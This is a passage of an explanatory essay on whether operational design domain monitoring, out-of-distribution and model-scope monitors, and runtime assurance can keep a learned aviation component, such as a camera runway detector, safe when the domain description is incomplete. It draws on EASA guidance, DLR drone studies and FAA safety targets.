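# Can operational design domain monitoring keep a learned flight component safe when the domain description is incomplete?

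## What an operational design domain is and how monitoring enforces it

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated function should work, such as altitude, speed, light and terrain. The term comes from self-driving cars. Aviation adopted it for learned components, which are aircraft functions trained on data rather than programmed with rules written by engineers. A typical example is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers can't check the network against a written rule, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a runway. But they can list the conditions they built it for, test it in those conditions, and fit the aircraft with a monitor that checks during flight whether the conditions hold. If they don't, a backup takes over.

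An operational design domain monitor compares readings with a list of limits that someone wrote down, and its weak spot is that the list may be incomplete. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) remark in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they could not specify the operating conditions well. How much protection does a monitor give when the list omits a condition?

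### One image, from the camera to the autopilot

A hypothetical twin-engined turboprop has a camera in its nose that sends images to a runway detector. The camera takes a picture in clear daylight, two nautical miles from the runway.

Before the network runs, an ODD monitor, which is a rule-based check on measured parameters, takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from the inertial sensors. It compares six values with limits from the landing task that Dario and colleagues study: distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, at most 4 degrees to either side of the runway's axis, roll and yaw within 10 degrees, and the nose between level and 8 degrees down. In this example, all six are in range. Next, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the grey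 levels are) and amount of edges, and checks that each value lies within the span that covers nearly all the training images. Then the network runs and draws a box around the runway. Last, an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks whether the values in the network's final layer before the output fall in the region that correct detections occupied during training.

If every check passes, the software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the picture, and the autopilot steers by it. If any check fails, a switch discards the box and the fallback takes over, which may be a radio landing aid, a simpler controller, a climb away from the runway, or the pilot. The sequence repeats with the next picture, a fraction of a second later. In this procedure, called gating, the aircraft uses the component's output only while the monitors indicate acceptable conditions.

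A research drone has flown a similar arrangement. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for people on a landing pad, so that an air taxi does not land on them. A safety switch marks the detector's output as trustworthy only if neither the ODD monitor nor the out-of-distribution monitor reports a problem. The switch builds on an older idea, runtime assurance, which the industry standard ASTM F3269-21 describes. In runtime assurance, a monitor supervises the outputs of a function too complex to prove safe beforehand and hands control to a recovery function when those outputs cross a preset threshold. Torens and colleagues extended that scheme to the inputs. Gating by ODD tests whether the conditions suit the component, while a runtime-assurance monitor as described in the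 standard tests whether the component's commands would bring the aircraft into danger, whatever the cause.

### The domain of the aircraft and the domain of the component

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain (OD) from the operational design domain (ODD). The OD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design the whole AI-based system, including abnormal and emergency operation. The ODD applies only to the learned component. It lists operating parameters with a range and a distribution for each, and records where the permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

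The concept paper is guidance and is not yet binding. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two later proposals: detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, from November 2025, and a third issue of the concept paper, dated June 2026, which EASA opened for comment for ten weeks.

The drone of Torens and colleagues shows how far apart the two domains can lie.

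| Parameter | OD (the drone) | ODD (the person detector) | Why the detector has the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | from higher up, a person covers fewer pixels |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | tilt changes how a person appears |

At 80 metres the detector is outside its ODD, even though the drone is within its own limits and nothing has broken. Every landing also takes the drone out of the detector's ODD, by bringing it below 20 metres. Leaving the ODD is therefore routine, and the designers need a response for each time it happens. Torens and colleagues say the numbers came from the available training data and from engineering judgment.

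EASA's definition includes distributions and dependencies as well as ranges, and a monitor cannot enforce all of it. A monitor can test a range with one altitude reading, but only a record of many flights could contradict a distribution such as "mostly between 30 and 40 metres". A monitor can also test dependencies, provided the engineers wrote them down.

The ODD is the formal part of the domain model, which is the engineers' whole description of the conditions the component will meet. The rest of the model may be scenario lists, assumptions in prose, or things the team takes for granted. EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for adequate training and test data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains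 and proposes a tabular language for doing so.

### Four sets of images, and three threats

Four sets of images help show what can go wrong. S contains every image the camera will deliver over the fleet's service life. O contains the images that satisfy the ODD. T, the training distribution, contains the images that could have come from the same source as the training data. M, the model scope, contains the images on which this particular network is correct.

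Engineers write the operational design domain (O) and sample the data (T). The set of images the network handles correctly (M) exists only in theory, as Dario and colleagues point out, because drawing its boundary would require the right answer for every possible image. Retraining the network changes M without changing O. Engineers can learn which conditions the aircraft meets in service (S) only by flying it.

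Dario and colleagues place T and M inside O, but acknowledge that this is a choice and that the sets need not nest in principle. When they checked the synthetic training images of a public landing dataset against the six limits above, only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images complied, and they removed the rest before training. They also leave aside images outside the ODD that the network would have handled correctly, on the ground that it should not be given such images. This nesting gives three kinds of threat, each with its own type of monitor.

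An *ODD violation* is an image in S but outside O. For example, a gust might roll the aircraft to 12 degrees, so that the image shows the runway at a slant the designers ruled out. The ODD monitor is meant to catch these violations. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them and regulators could in principle certify them.

An *out-of-distribution input inside the ODD* lies in O but outside T. Suppose all the training pictures show airports in summer and the aircraft approaches over snow on a clear winter morning. The ODD permits the flight, so the fault is in the data collection, which didn't cover all the permitted conditions. The input may differ only in appearance, as with snow or different light (a covariate shift), or the scene may contain something new (a semantic shift). Semantic shifts are harder to monitor because the monitor has to interpret the content of the image as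 well as its statistics.

An *error on an ordinary input* lies in T but outside M. The picture looks like thousands in the training set, but the network still puts the box in the wrong place. Engineers can rarely explain why, although deliberate attacks with imperceptibly altered images are one known cause. Neither input monitor has anything to detect, but an OMS monitor might detect the error because it checks the network's internal values or outputs.

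The literature does not use these terms consistently. Many methods published as "OOD detection" use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues reclassify them as OMS monitors because an unusual internal value could come from an unusual image or from the network mishandling a normal one.

A threat also doesn't always cause a failure, because the network may handle the snow correctly. The drawback of a cautious OOD monitor is that it may reject the picture anyway, in which case the aircraft loses a correct answer and switches to its fallback unnecessarily.

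### Three ways for the description to be incomplete

All of this takes O as given. But the engineers who wrote it may have written it badly, and it matters how.

The engineers who describe an operational design domain (ODD) may miss a parameter altogether. A rule can catch an outlier, which is outside the range of a parameter already on the list. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that lies inside the ODD by the existing parameters but would lie outside if the ODD were described correctly, with at least one more parameter. For example, a solar park built next to a small airport might have long dark rows with pale edges parallel to the runway, and from two miles out the runway-detection network might draw its box around them. The ODD monitor would accept the image because position, attitude, daylight and runway markings are all within limits, and it has no rule about what stands beside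 the runway.

Torens and colleagues tested a milder case by putting three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens on the last of twelve flights. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, well within the ranges in the table. Altitude, speed and angle readings can't reveal the tape, but image properties might, which is the argument for a second monitor that checks the picture. However, the list of image properties, which Torens and colleagues drew up after interviewing perception experts, can also be incomplete. Blur changes the amount of edges in a picture, but a solar park in one corner may leave brightness, saturation, entropy and edges almost unchanged. The second monitor would then have the same gap as the ODD it was meant to compensate for.

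ODD monitoring can partly compensate for an incomplete domain description by enforcing a limit on something measurable, such as place. Torens and colleagues restricted their drone to a small part of one airfield with a uniform background to make unforeseen features less likely, and the monitor checked that the drone stayed there. Such a limit can exclude conditions that nobody thought to list if they lie outside the permitted area, but it does not protect against changes inside it.

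A second possibility is that the list includes every relevant parameter but a limit is wrong or a dependency is missing. For example, the ODD of the turboprop's detector might allow runways from 18 to 45 metres wide and distances up to 3 nautical miles. Each range is sound when the other parameter is favourable. From 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres), a 45-metre runway spans 45/5,556 radians, or about 0.46 degrees, while an 18-metre runway spans only 0.19 degrees. If the network needs at least 0.46 degrees, it can handle the 18-metre runway only within 1.2 nautical miles. The distance limit should therefore depend on width: maximum distance in nautical miles = width in metres ÷ 15. Without this dependency, the monitor accepts an 18-metre runway at 2.5 nautical miles, even though it measures both quantities accurately. A wrong limit on a single parameter causes the same kind of failure, for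 instance a roll limit of 10 degrees for a network that already degrades at 7.

Finally, the ODD may include a condition that the aircraft does not measure. Dario and colleagues define an ODD that requires clear daylight with no fog or rain, but their monitor checks only the six position and attitude values because their dataset has no weather information. This doesn't show that sensors couldn't detect those conditions, but an aircraft in flight can have the same gap. For example, the airport may report good visibility, and ten minutes later a bank of fog may drift between the aircraft and the runway when nothing on board measures visibility along the camera's line of sight.

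The fog is foreseen but unmonitored, so a better sensor or a fresher report would deal with it. An *unanticipated condition*, as used from here on, is one that affects the component but is not represented in the domain model, such as the solar park or the combined effect of narrow and distant. (A roll limit set too wide is a borderline case, because the model includes roll but its limit allows 9 degrees when it shouldn't.) An unanticipated condition satisfies every listed limit, so it sits inside O and never counts as an ODD violation. The model has no rule for it, so something else has to catch it.

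### What counts as safe enough

How much this matters depends on the harm a wrong box can cause. For large aeroplanes, regulators classify failure conditions by severity and set an allowable probability for each class. The United States version is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular.

| Class | Effect on the aeroplane | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
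|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly reduced function or safety margin | discomfort | order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | significantly reduced function or margin | distress, possibly injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | largely reduced function or margin | serious or fatal injury to a few | order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | normally loss of the aircraft | multiple deaths | order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

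A further class, with no safety effect, has no probability requirement. The figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, is meant to make them so rare that none is expected in the life of a fleet. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours, so a failure condition at exactly that rate would be expected to occur 0.09 times. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines and considers meeting them some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

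Another rule, which sets no numerical limit, is that no single failure may be catastrophic. The FAA allows a narrow exception when the failure does harm only in operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote. To use that exception for a runway detector, a designer would have to show how rarely the harmful conditions occur, but would have no figure for a condition nobody has listed.

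The class of the turboprop's detector depends on its job. A wrong box may be a minor matter if the detector only draws it on a display and the pilot also has a working radio aid and a clear view. If the detector alone guides the landing, a wrong box at 30 metres could kill everyone on board.

Residual risk is what remains with the monitors and the fallback in place. For unanticipated conditions it breaks down into five quantities. Let λ be how often the aircraft meets such a condition, per flight hour; e the probability that the component is then dangerously wrong; d the probability that some monitor rejects the wrong output in time; h the probability that an accepted wrong output ends in an accident; and b the probability that the fallback fails after a rejection. Then:

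risk per flight hour = λ × e × [(1 − d) × h + d × b]

As an example with made-up values, suppose the aircraft meets an unanticipated condition once in 10,000 hours, the component errs in one such case out of ten, the monitors catch nine errors in ten, one accepted error in ten ends in an accident, and the fallback fails once in a thousand times. The accident rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target for catastrophic failures. Even with perfect monitors (d = 1), fallback failures alone would give a rate of 10⁻⁸, ten times the target. False alarms in ordinary flight add to the total because each one also puts the aircraft on its fallback.

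An ODD supplies none of the five numbers. If the missing item is a parameter nobody listed, a monitor that checks only the ODD can raise d only if the condition also happens to push a listed parameter out of range. The remaining protection then has to come from other monitors that raise d, limits on the aircraft's behaviour that lower h, and a fallback good enough to keep b small. Whether this protection is enough depends on λ, the rate of events that nobody has thought of.

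## The case for specifying the domain and monitoring the inputs

EASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) rely heavily on the ODD, even though it supplies none of the five numbers in the risk formula. They do so because test results mean little until someone states the conditions they apply to. If a monitor then confines the detector to those conditions, the test results apply to actual flights.

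### Declared limits, from wings to networks

Aviation already approves aircraft this way. A manufacturer declares a range of speeds, altitudes and loads, called the flight envelope, tests the aircraft across that range rather than at every possible speed, and fits instruments and warnings that help the crew stay inside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts from this practice and uses a flight envelope as its worked example. EASA also treats recording operating conditions as established practice, but says that the usual process isn't formal enough for AI-based systems and that a description written for a whole aircraft is too coarse for choosing training data.

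A narrow domain also saves work. A detector that operates only by day needs no pictures taken at night, but somebody has to make sure nobody uses it at night. Torens, Gupta and colleagues note in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (DLR, 2024) that the pilot could do this but already has enough to do, so they argue for an automatic monitor.

What about a condition that nobody listed? The best reply open to this view is that an unwritten domain would be no more complete. The engineers would make the same assumptions about landscapes and light, and a reviewer would have no list to object to. A limit on time can also exclude unlisted conditions, much as the drone's restriction to one airfield does. Torens and Gupta (2025) give the example of a function that may operate only between 10 am and 2 pm, which at middle latitudes in summer rules out low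 sun, long shadows and dusk glare. (In a Norwegian December it would rule out much less.)

The comparison with the flight envelope is weak in one respect. Engineers know from aerodynamics which quantities matter to a wing, so they have a principled way to choose which ones the envelope should include. They have no comparable theory of which features of a landscape matter to a particular neural network, so an ODD can resemble a flight envelope without being as trustworthy.

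### What EASA asks of an applicant

EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under objective DA-02, the applicant writes the requirements for the learned component, covering safety, security, function and interfaces. The operational requirements include monitoring the ODD and performance, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and recording data. The applicant therefore plans the monitors together with the network, while there is still time to choose sensors for them.

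DA-03 requires the applicant to define the ODD's parameters and trace them, where possible, to parameters of the wider OD. Some have no counterpart there, such as camera contrast or the blur that vibration causes. EASA expects the work to take several rounds, in which engineers look for edge cases, outliers and the "novelties" that point to a missing parameter, so the ODD can still be corrected during the training phase.

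EASA suggests that developers could end the rounds once the model meets its performance requirements. This is a weak test of completeness, because if no airport in the data has a solar park beside the runway, the detector can meet every target while the domain description still lacks that parameter.

Under DA-07, experts on the aircraft system and on the component review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. Stefani (2026), with collision-avoidance systems in mind, reads the guidance as an obligation to demonstrate completeness. A review alone seems unlikely to do that.

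The next group of objectives applies in flight:

- EXP-05 calls for the ability to monitor that inputs lie within the ODD, in range and in distribution.
- EXP-06 calls for the same ability for outputs, which have to stay within specified performance boundaries.
- EXP-07 applies to the component's confidence. A separate objective, EXP-04, asks the system to indicate how confident it is in each output, and EXP-07 asks for a check that this stays within a specified level.

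In its explanation of EXP-07, EASA assumes that an AI-based system's outputs may not always be fully reliable. If EASA had considered input monitoring sufficient, it would have had little reason to add EXP-06 and EXP-07.

Under these objectives, as worded, the system should be able to monitor and, under EXP-08, record the results, but it does not have to discard a suspect output. That action appears later in the concept paper, under "safety risk mitigation". Under SRM-01, the applicant considers whether the evidence about training and explainability is sufficient or the aircraft needs a further layer of protection, taking into account experience in service, the degree of automation and how critical the function is. SRM-02 then calls for that layer, which may have to be independent of the learned component. EASA's examples are a monitor on the component's output that shuts the function down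 and recovers through a traditional backup, and a switch that lets the user turn the function off.

EASA lets applicants use this backup layer to make up for gaps in the learning assurance, which is the evidence that training produced a component that meets its requirements. The ODD is part of that evidence. Applicants cannot use the layer to make up for gaps in the "trustworthiness analysis", which contains the safety assessment and the definition of the OD. If the engineers listed solar parks in the OD but forgot them in the ODD, the applicant could cite the backup as mitigation. If they forgot them in both, which seems more likely, the applicant could not cite it, although the backup would work equally well in flight.

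EASA also limits how much may depend on a learned component. Aviation standards use letters to grade how rigorously an item must be developed, with A for items whose failure could be catastrophic and B for those whose failure could be hazardous. For now, EASA will not accept applications whose learned part contains an item at level A or B. If the component learned from unlabelled data, the highest level allowed is D. The turboprop's detector could therefore qualify as a display aid but not as the only guide to a landing, however good its ODD monitor. The agency concedes that current technology may not meet some of its objectives.

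### Rules still in draft

EASA is turning this guidance into rules in two steps. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the notice's main subjects. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular fields of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned year for that proposal.

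In September 2026, AVweb reported that comments on the first notice had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that the second proposal was still to come. The specifications are therefore not yet binding, and their wording may change. However, EASA can already apply the concept paper to a single project, for example through a certification review item, a document that settles a compliance question for one aircraft or system.

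Once adopted, the specifications will carry more legal weight than a concept paper and give applicants a firmer basis for design. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper also extends the guidance to more automated functions, and EASA's announcement describes operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. A pilot looking out of the window can notice a row of solar panels even though no monitor has a rule about them. Without that pilot, safety depends more on the ODD and its monitors.

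Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. If engineers leave a condition out of the simulator, it is missing from the training experience as well as from the ODD.

A joint group of SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been working on an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In March 2024 the standard was still in development, according to EASA, which expected to refine its own guidance as the work progressed. The delay matters to an incomplete ODD because EASA wants industry standards to define the ODD parameters. Until such a standard exists, each applicant has to decide which parameters to include.

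In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It also advises authorities to ask what the system should not do, whether the tests cover abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions are sensible, and they show that EASA does not expect the declaration to settle everything by the time of approval.

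### From a domain model to rules that run

Building a working monitor from an ODD takes more than copying out a table. In the 2024 DLR study, researchers work through the whole process for the drone that looks for people on a landing pad.

Engineers begin with a tree of everything they consider relevant. One branch covers the environment, including weather, airborne particles, radio links and light. Another covers fixed objects such as landing pads, trees and buildings, and a third covers moving ones, including the drone itself. The ranges attached to the tree make up the OD, and engineers then select narrower ranges for the ODD. This keeps the two consistent, but a parameter missing from the tree is also missing from every ODD derived from it.

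The modelling tool exports the ODD as a structured text file. For altitude, the file contains the limits of 20 and 50 metres and also warning levels at 25 and 45, so that the monitor can report an approaching limit. A program converts each value into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. An RTLola rule, called a trigger, states the condition that counts as a violation. The generated rule for the lower limit is:

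`trigger alt < 200.0 "alt lower bound exceeded"`

The altitude is 20 metres in the ODD, which uses height above the ground, and 200 metres in the rule, which uses the height above sea level given by the drone's receiver. The 180-metre difference is presumably the elevation of the airfield. The drone's log also gives altitude in millimetres, so someone has to convert the units. The program cannot match "Altitude_m" in the model to "alt" in the log, so for now an engineer has to link them by hand.

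Mistakes in this step can make monitoring fail even when the ODD is complete. Torens and colleagues take the drone's values from at least two log files, and the name of one refers to the attitude *setpoint*, the attitude that the autopilot commands. A monitor that reads roll from such a file checks the commanded roll instead of the actual roll. If a gust tips the drone to 12 degrees while the autopilot commands 3, the monitor won't detect that the drone has broken the 10-degree rule.

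The team ran its rules on logs from real flights, where the monitor found a violation of the altitude limit. It also used a simulated Boeing 737 with a learned component that detects other aircraft. The ODD for this simulation covers altitudes from 10,000 to 15,000 feet and speeds from 300 to 430 miles per hour. The flight began inside those limits, then a script changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft outside them, while the simulator logged the aircraft's state every 200 milliseconds. The exercise is good evidence that the translation works, but it provides no evidence about omissions from the ODD, because the team produced each artificial violation by exceeding a limit the ODD already included.

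Engineers can test RTLola rules on recorded flights before relying on them in new ones, and a compiler can turn the rules into C++ or Rust code for use on board. Because each rule is short and explicit, a reviewer can check it against the ODD line by line.

Some conditions are harder to monitor this way. No single sensor measures "cloudy" or "urban". Torens and colleagues discuss defining such terms by measurable quantities, for instance counting rain as light when the droplet size and the rainfall rate are both below set values. For other conditions, the aircraft may have no suitable sensor, or the sensor may fail. The team concludes that nobody can safely use the component if the monitor cannot determine the ODD. This rule closes the gap that fog leaves in the turboprop's monitoring, but because the ODD requires clear air, the detector would have to stay off until some instrument or outside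 service could report the visibility ahead.

### Measuring how unusual a picture is

Operational design domain (ODD) rules check quantities that engineers chose and can name, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor derives its limits from the training images. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a study with the company Daedalean, includes OOD detection in the safety assessment.

The simplest input monitor sets a permitted range for each image statistic, and false alarms add up across the statistics. If each of four ranges covers 99 per cent of the training images, up to 4 per cent of ordinary images would fail at least one check. Wider ranges reduce false alarms but let through more of the unusual images.

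Separate spans have the same weakness as an ODD without dependencies, since two values can each be ordinary while their combination is not. The Mahalanobis distance deals with this. It measures how far a picture lies from the average training image, and takes into account how much each statistic varies and which statistics rise and fall together:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of statistics for the new picture, μ the list of their averages in training, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the statistics vary alone and together. For two statistics the formula reduces to

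D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the picture differs from the average, and ρ is the correlation between the two statistics.

In a made-up example, the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and an average edge score of 30 with a standard deviation of 5. Bright days tend to give crisp pictures, so the two measures have a correlation of 0.8. A new picture has brightness 150 and edge score 37.5, both 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its D² is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5, so D is about 1.6. Another picture is just as bright, but its edge score is 22.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations below average. Its D² is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5, so D is about 4.7.

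Limits of two standard deviations on each statistic would accept both pictures, but a monitor that rejects distances above 3.03 would reject the second. If the statistics follow a normal distribution, only one training image in a hundred exceeds that threshold. A bright scene with few edges might well be sunlit haze, which the turboprop's ODD excludes but its ODD monitor cannot detect.

Suppose, by contrast, that the solar park raises brightness by 0.2 standard deviations and the edge score by 0.4. D² is then 0.2, which by this measure makes the picture more ordinary than about nine in ten of the training images, so no sensible threshold would reject it. Adding more statistics might help if someone guesses the right ones.

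### Inside the network and at its output

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses what the network has computed. This avoids some of the guessing, because the network has already reduced the image to the features that determine its answer.

One method is box abstraction. Engineers run the training images through the network, keep those on which it was correct, and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one of its later layers. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In flight, the monitor rejects any image whose values fall outside the box. The check needs only two comparisons per neuron, so it is fast and easy to verify.

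A single box around all the correct detections can include large areas where none of them fell. Suppose a layer has just two values. For correct detections close to the runway, the first value lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second between 0 and 1, and for those far away the ranges are swapped. One box around both groups runs from 0 to 3.5 in each direction, so it accepts a picture with both values at 3, even though no correct detection was near that point. Engineers can avoid this by grouping the correct detections first and drawing a smaller box around each group.

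False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a layer has 512 values and each leaves its range on one ordinary picture in a thousand. If the values varied independently, the monitor would reject about 40 per cent of ordinary pictures. Real internal values are not independent, so the actual figure would differ, but designers still have to widen the ranges or tolerate a few values outside them, and either choice makes the monitor miss some abnormal pictures it would otherwise have detected.

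A confidence threshold is simpler. The detector gives each box a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor rejects boxes that score below 0.7, for example. Engineers can check on test images whether the scores match the detector's accuracy, so that boxes scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. But this match holds only for images like those in the test set. Training rewards the network for giving high scores to things that look like runways, and the solar park may closely resemble one. An unanticipated condition can therefore produce a wrong box with a high score. Engineers can instead train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, but this helps less if all the networks were trained on the same airports.

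A monitor can check for consistency over time because an aircraft moves smoothly. At 120 knots (about 62 metres per second) and ten pictures a second, the turboprop travels about 6 metres between pictures. If the position calculated from the image jumps 80 metres sideways between two pictures, at least one of the two boxes is wrong. This check is good at catching errors that come and go from one picture to the next.

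If the network mistakes a solar park for a runway, it may put its box on the same panels in every picture, and the calculated position will then change as smoothly as a correct one. A comparison with another sensor can still expose the error. If the strip of panels is 60 metres wide, the runway is 30, and the software estimates distance from apparent width, it will place the aircraft at half the true distance. The calculated closing speed will then be 31 metres per second while satellite navigation gives 62. If the panels are as wide as the runway, the speeds will agree, and the only sign left will be a constant sideways error, which the monitor can find by comparing positions. That check needs an accurate position from another source, and designers may want a camera specifically for when satellite navigation fails.

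### Which gaps each monitor could close

The table shows what each of these monitors could detect in principle when the ODD, or the monitoring of it, is incomplete in one of three ways. It does not give measured detection rates.

| Monitor | Missing parameter (solar park) | Missing dependency (narrow runway, far away) | Listed but unmeasured condition (fog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD rules | Only if a listed parameter also leaves its range | No, because each value is within its own limits | No, unless missing data counts as a violation |
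| Limits on image statistics | Only if the scene alters a chosen statistic | Unlikely, since the picture as a whole looks normal | Yes, if the fog dulls the picture enough |
| Mahalanobis distance | Only if it alters the chosen statistics or their usual combination | Yes, if width and distance are among the inputs and the combination was rare in training | Yes, including some haze that separate limits accept |
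| Box on internal values | Only if the network computes something unlike its correct detections | Perhaps, if small runways give unusual values | Perhaps |
| Confidence threshold | Only if the score drops | Perhaps, since a faint runway may lower the score | Perhaps |
| Consistency over time | Only if the output jumps or conflicts with another sensor | If the box flickers | If the box flickers |

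Missing dependencies and unmeasured conditions are the easier cases for this view. Engineers already know the quantities involved, so a better rule or a new sensor can make most of the doubtful entries reliable. In the column for a missing parameter, no entry is an unconditional yes, because each depends on the unlisted condition being detectable in something the engineers chose to measure.

Combining monitors helps most when they miss different errors. Three monitors that each catch half of the wrong outputs will together catch seven in eight if their misses are independent, but only half if they all miss the same ones. Image limits, Mahalanobis distances, boxes and confidence scores all depend on the training images, so an airport type absent from those images can cause several of them to fail at once. A comparison with satellite navigation or a radio aid uses a different source, so it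 has a better chance of catching an error that the image-based monitors all miss.

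## The case for limiting what the aircraft may do, whatever the input

A wrong box around a solar park becomes dangerous only when the autopilot steers by it, and then the aircraft's position, speed and heading start to go wrong too. Runtime assurance therefore monitors the aircraft's state and hands control to a fallback while the fallback can still save the aircraft. If the monitor and the fallback both work, nobody has to list everything that could mislead the network, because the response to a solar park, a snowfield or a dirty lens is the same.

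In the risk formula, runtime assurance lowers h, the probability that an accepted wrong output ends in an accident. In the made-up example, the network was dangerously wrong once in 100,000 flight hours, so with no other monitor, h would have to be one in ten thousand to meet the target for catastrophic failures. That error rate depends on a guess at how often unlisted conditions occur. An engineer who won't make that guess, and instead assumes the network may be wrong once every hour, needs an h of one in a billion.

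### Simple software in charge of complex software

Suppose a program sorts lists very fast, but nobody can prove that it always sorts them correctly. A few lines of code can check whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, or no answer arrives in time, a slow method that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list instead. The combined system always delivers a sorted list, whatever the fast program does.

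Computer scientists applied this idea to control systems in the 1990s under the name Simplex. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and co-authors on upgrading control software safely while it runs. Lui Sha used Simplex in an aerospace setting in 2001 and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". A Simplex system has a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, which run in parallel according to *Certified Control* (2021). Engineers build the high-assurance controller with conservative methods, but the high-performance one can be as complex as they like and may be a neural network.

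Unlike a list, an aircraft cannot be restored to its original state after an error. Once the high-performance controller has flown it into a steep dive at low altitude, even a perfect fallback controller cannot recover it. The check therefore has to cover where the aircraft could go next, and most of the theory since 2001 deals with how far ahead that check must extend.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory adopted the term "run time assurance" in 2013. Two years later, John Schierman and co-authors extended the scheme to several fallbacks and several levels of control, from steering one aircraft to planning a fleet's mission. The standards body ASTM published its first standard on the subject, for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft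 but allows for use on crewed ones.

Limiting what the aircraft may do is attractive for learned components because the safety guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works inside, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out. Engineers can replace or retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof, and the proof gets no harder as the controller gets more complex.

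### When the switch has to happen

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish permitted states from safe ones. In their example, an aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. At 31 metres it obeys the rule, but if it is closing too fast to turn away in time, it will break the rule whatever anyone does next. A state is safe only if the aircraft can stay within the permitted states from then on. That depends on who or what is flying it, so a better fallback makes more states safe.

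*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe indefinitely. It would seem natural to switch when the aircraft leaves the permitted states, but by then inertia and delay may already have made an accident certain, as *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. The usual condition is therefore stricter:

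leave the component in control only while Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the aircraft's current state and T is the reaction delay. Reach(x, T) is the set of states the aircraft could enter during that delay, and R is the set of recoverable states. If any state in Reach(x, T) lies outside R, the fallback has to take over now.

The delay includes the time between checks. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, the monitor runs at a fixed interval and switches to the trusted controller whenever the robot could leave the safe region within two intervals. Halving the interval lets the untrusted controller work closer to the edge of that region. It also brings the point where the trusted controller takes over closer to the point where it hands control back, so the system may switch between controllers more often.

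A taxiing aircraft illustrates the condition. A network with a camera steers it along the centreline of a runway 45 metres wide, so each edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline. The outer wheels are 4 metres from the middle of the aircraft, which leaves 18.5 metres for the aircraft to stray before a wheel leaves the paved surface. The aircraft is rolling at 10 metres per second and has turned 10 degrees away from the centreline, so it is moving sideways at 10 × sin 10°, or about 1.7 metres per second.

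The monitor and the switch need 1 second to react, which costs 1.7 metres. The fallback then needs another 5 metres of sideways room to straighten the aircraft out. The latest point at which the monitor can order the switch is

18.5 − 1.7 − 5 = 11.8 metres from the centreline.

ASTM divides operation into a nominal region, a recovery region and failure. For this aircraft, at this speed and heading, they are as follows.

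| Distance from centreline | Region in the standard | Who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.8 m | Nominal | The network |
| 11.8 to 18.5 m | Recovery | The fallback, which tries to return the aircraft to the nominal region |
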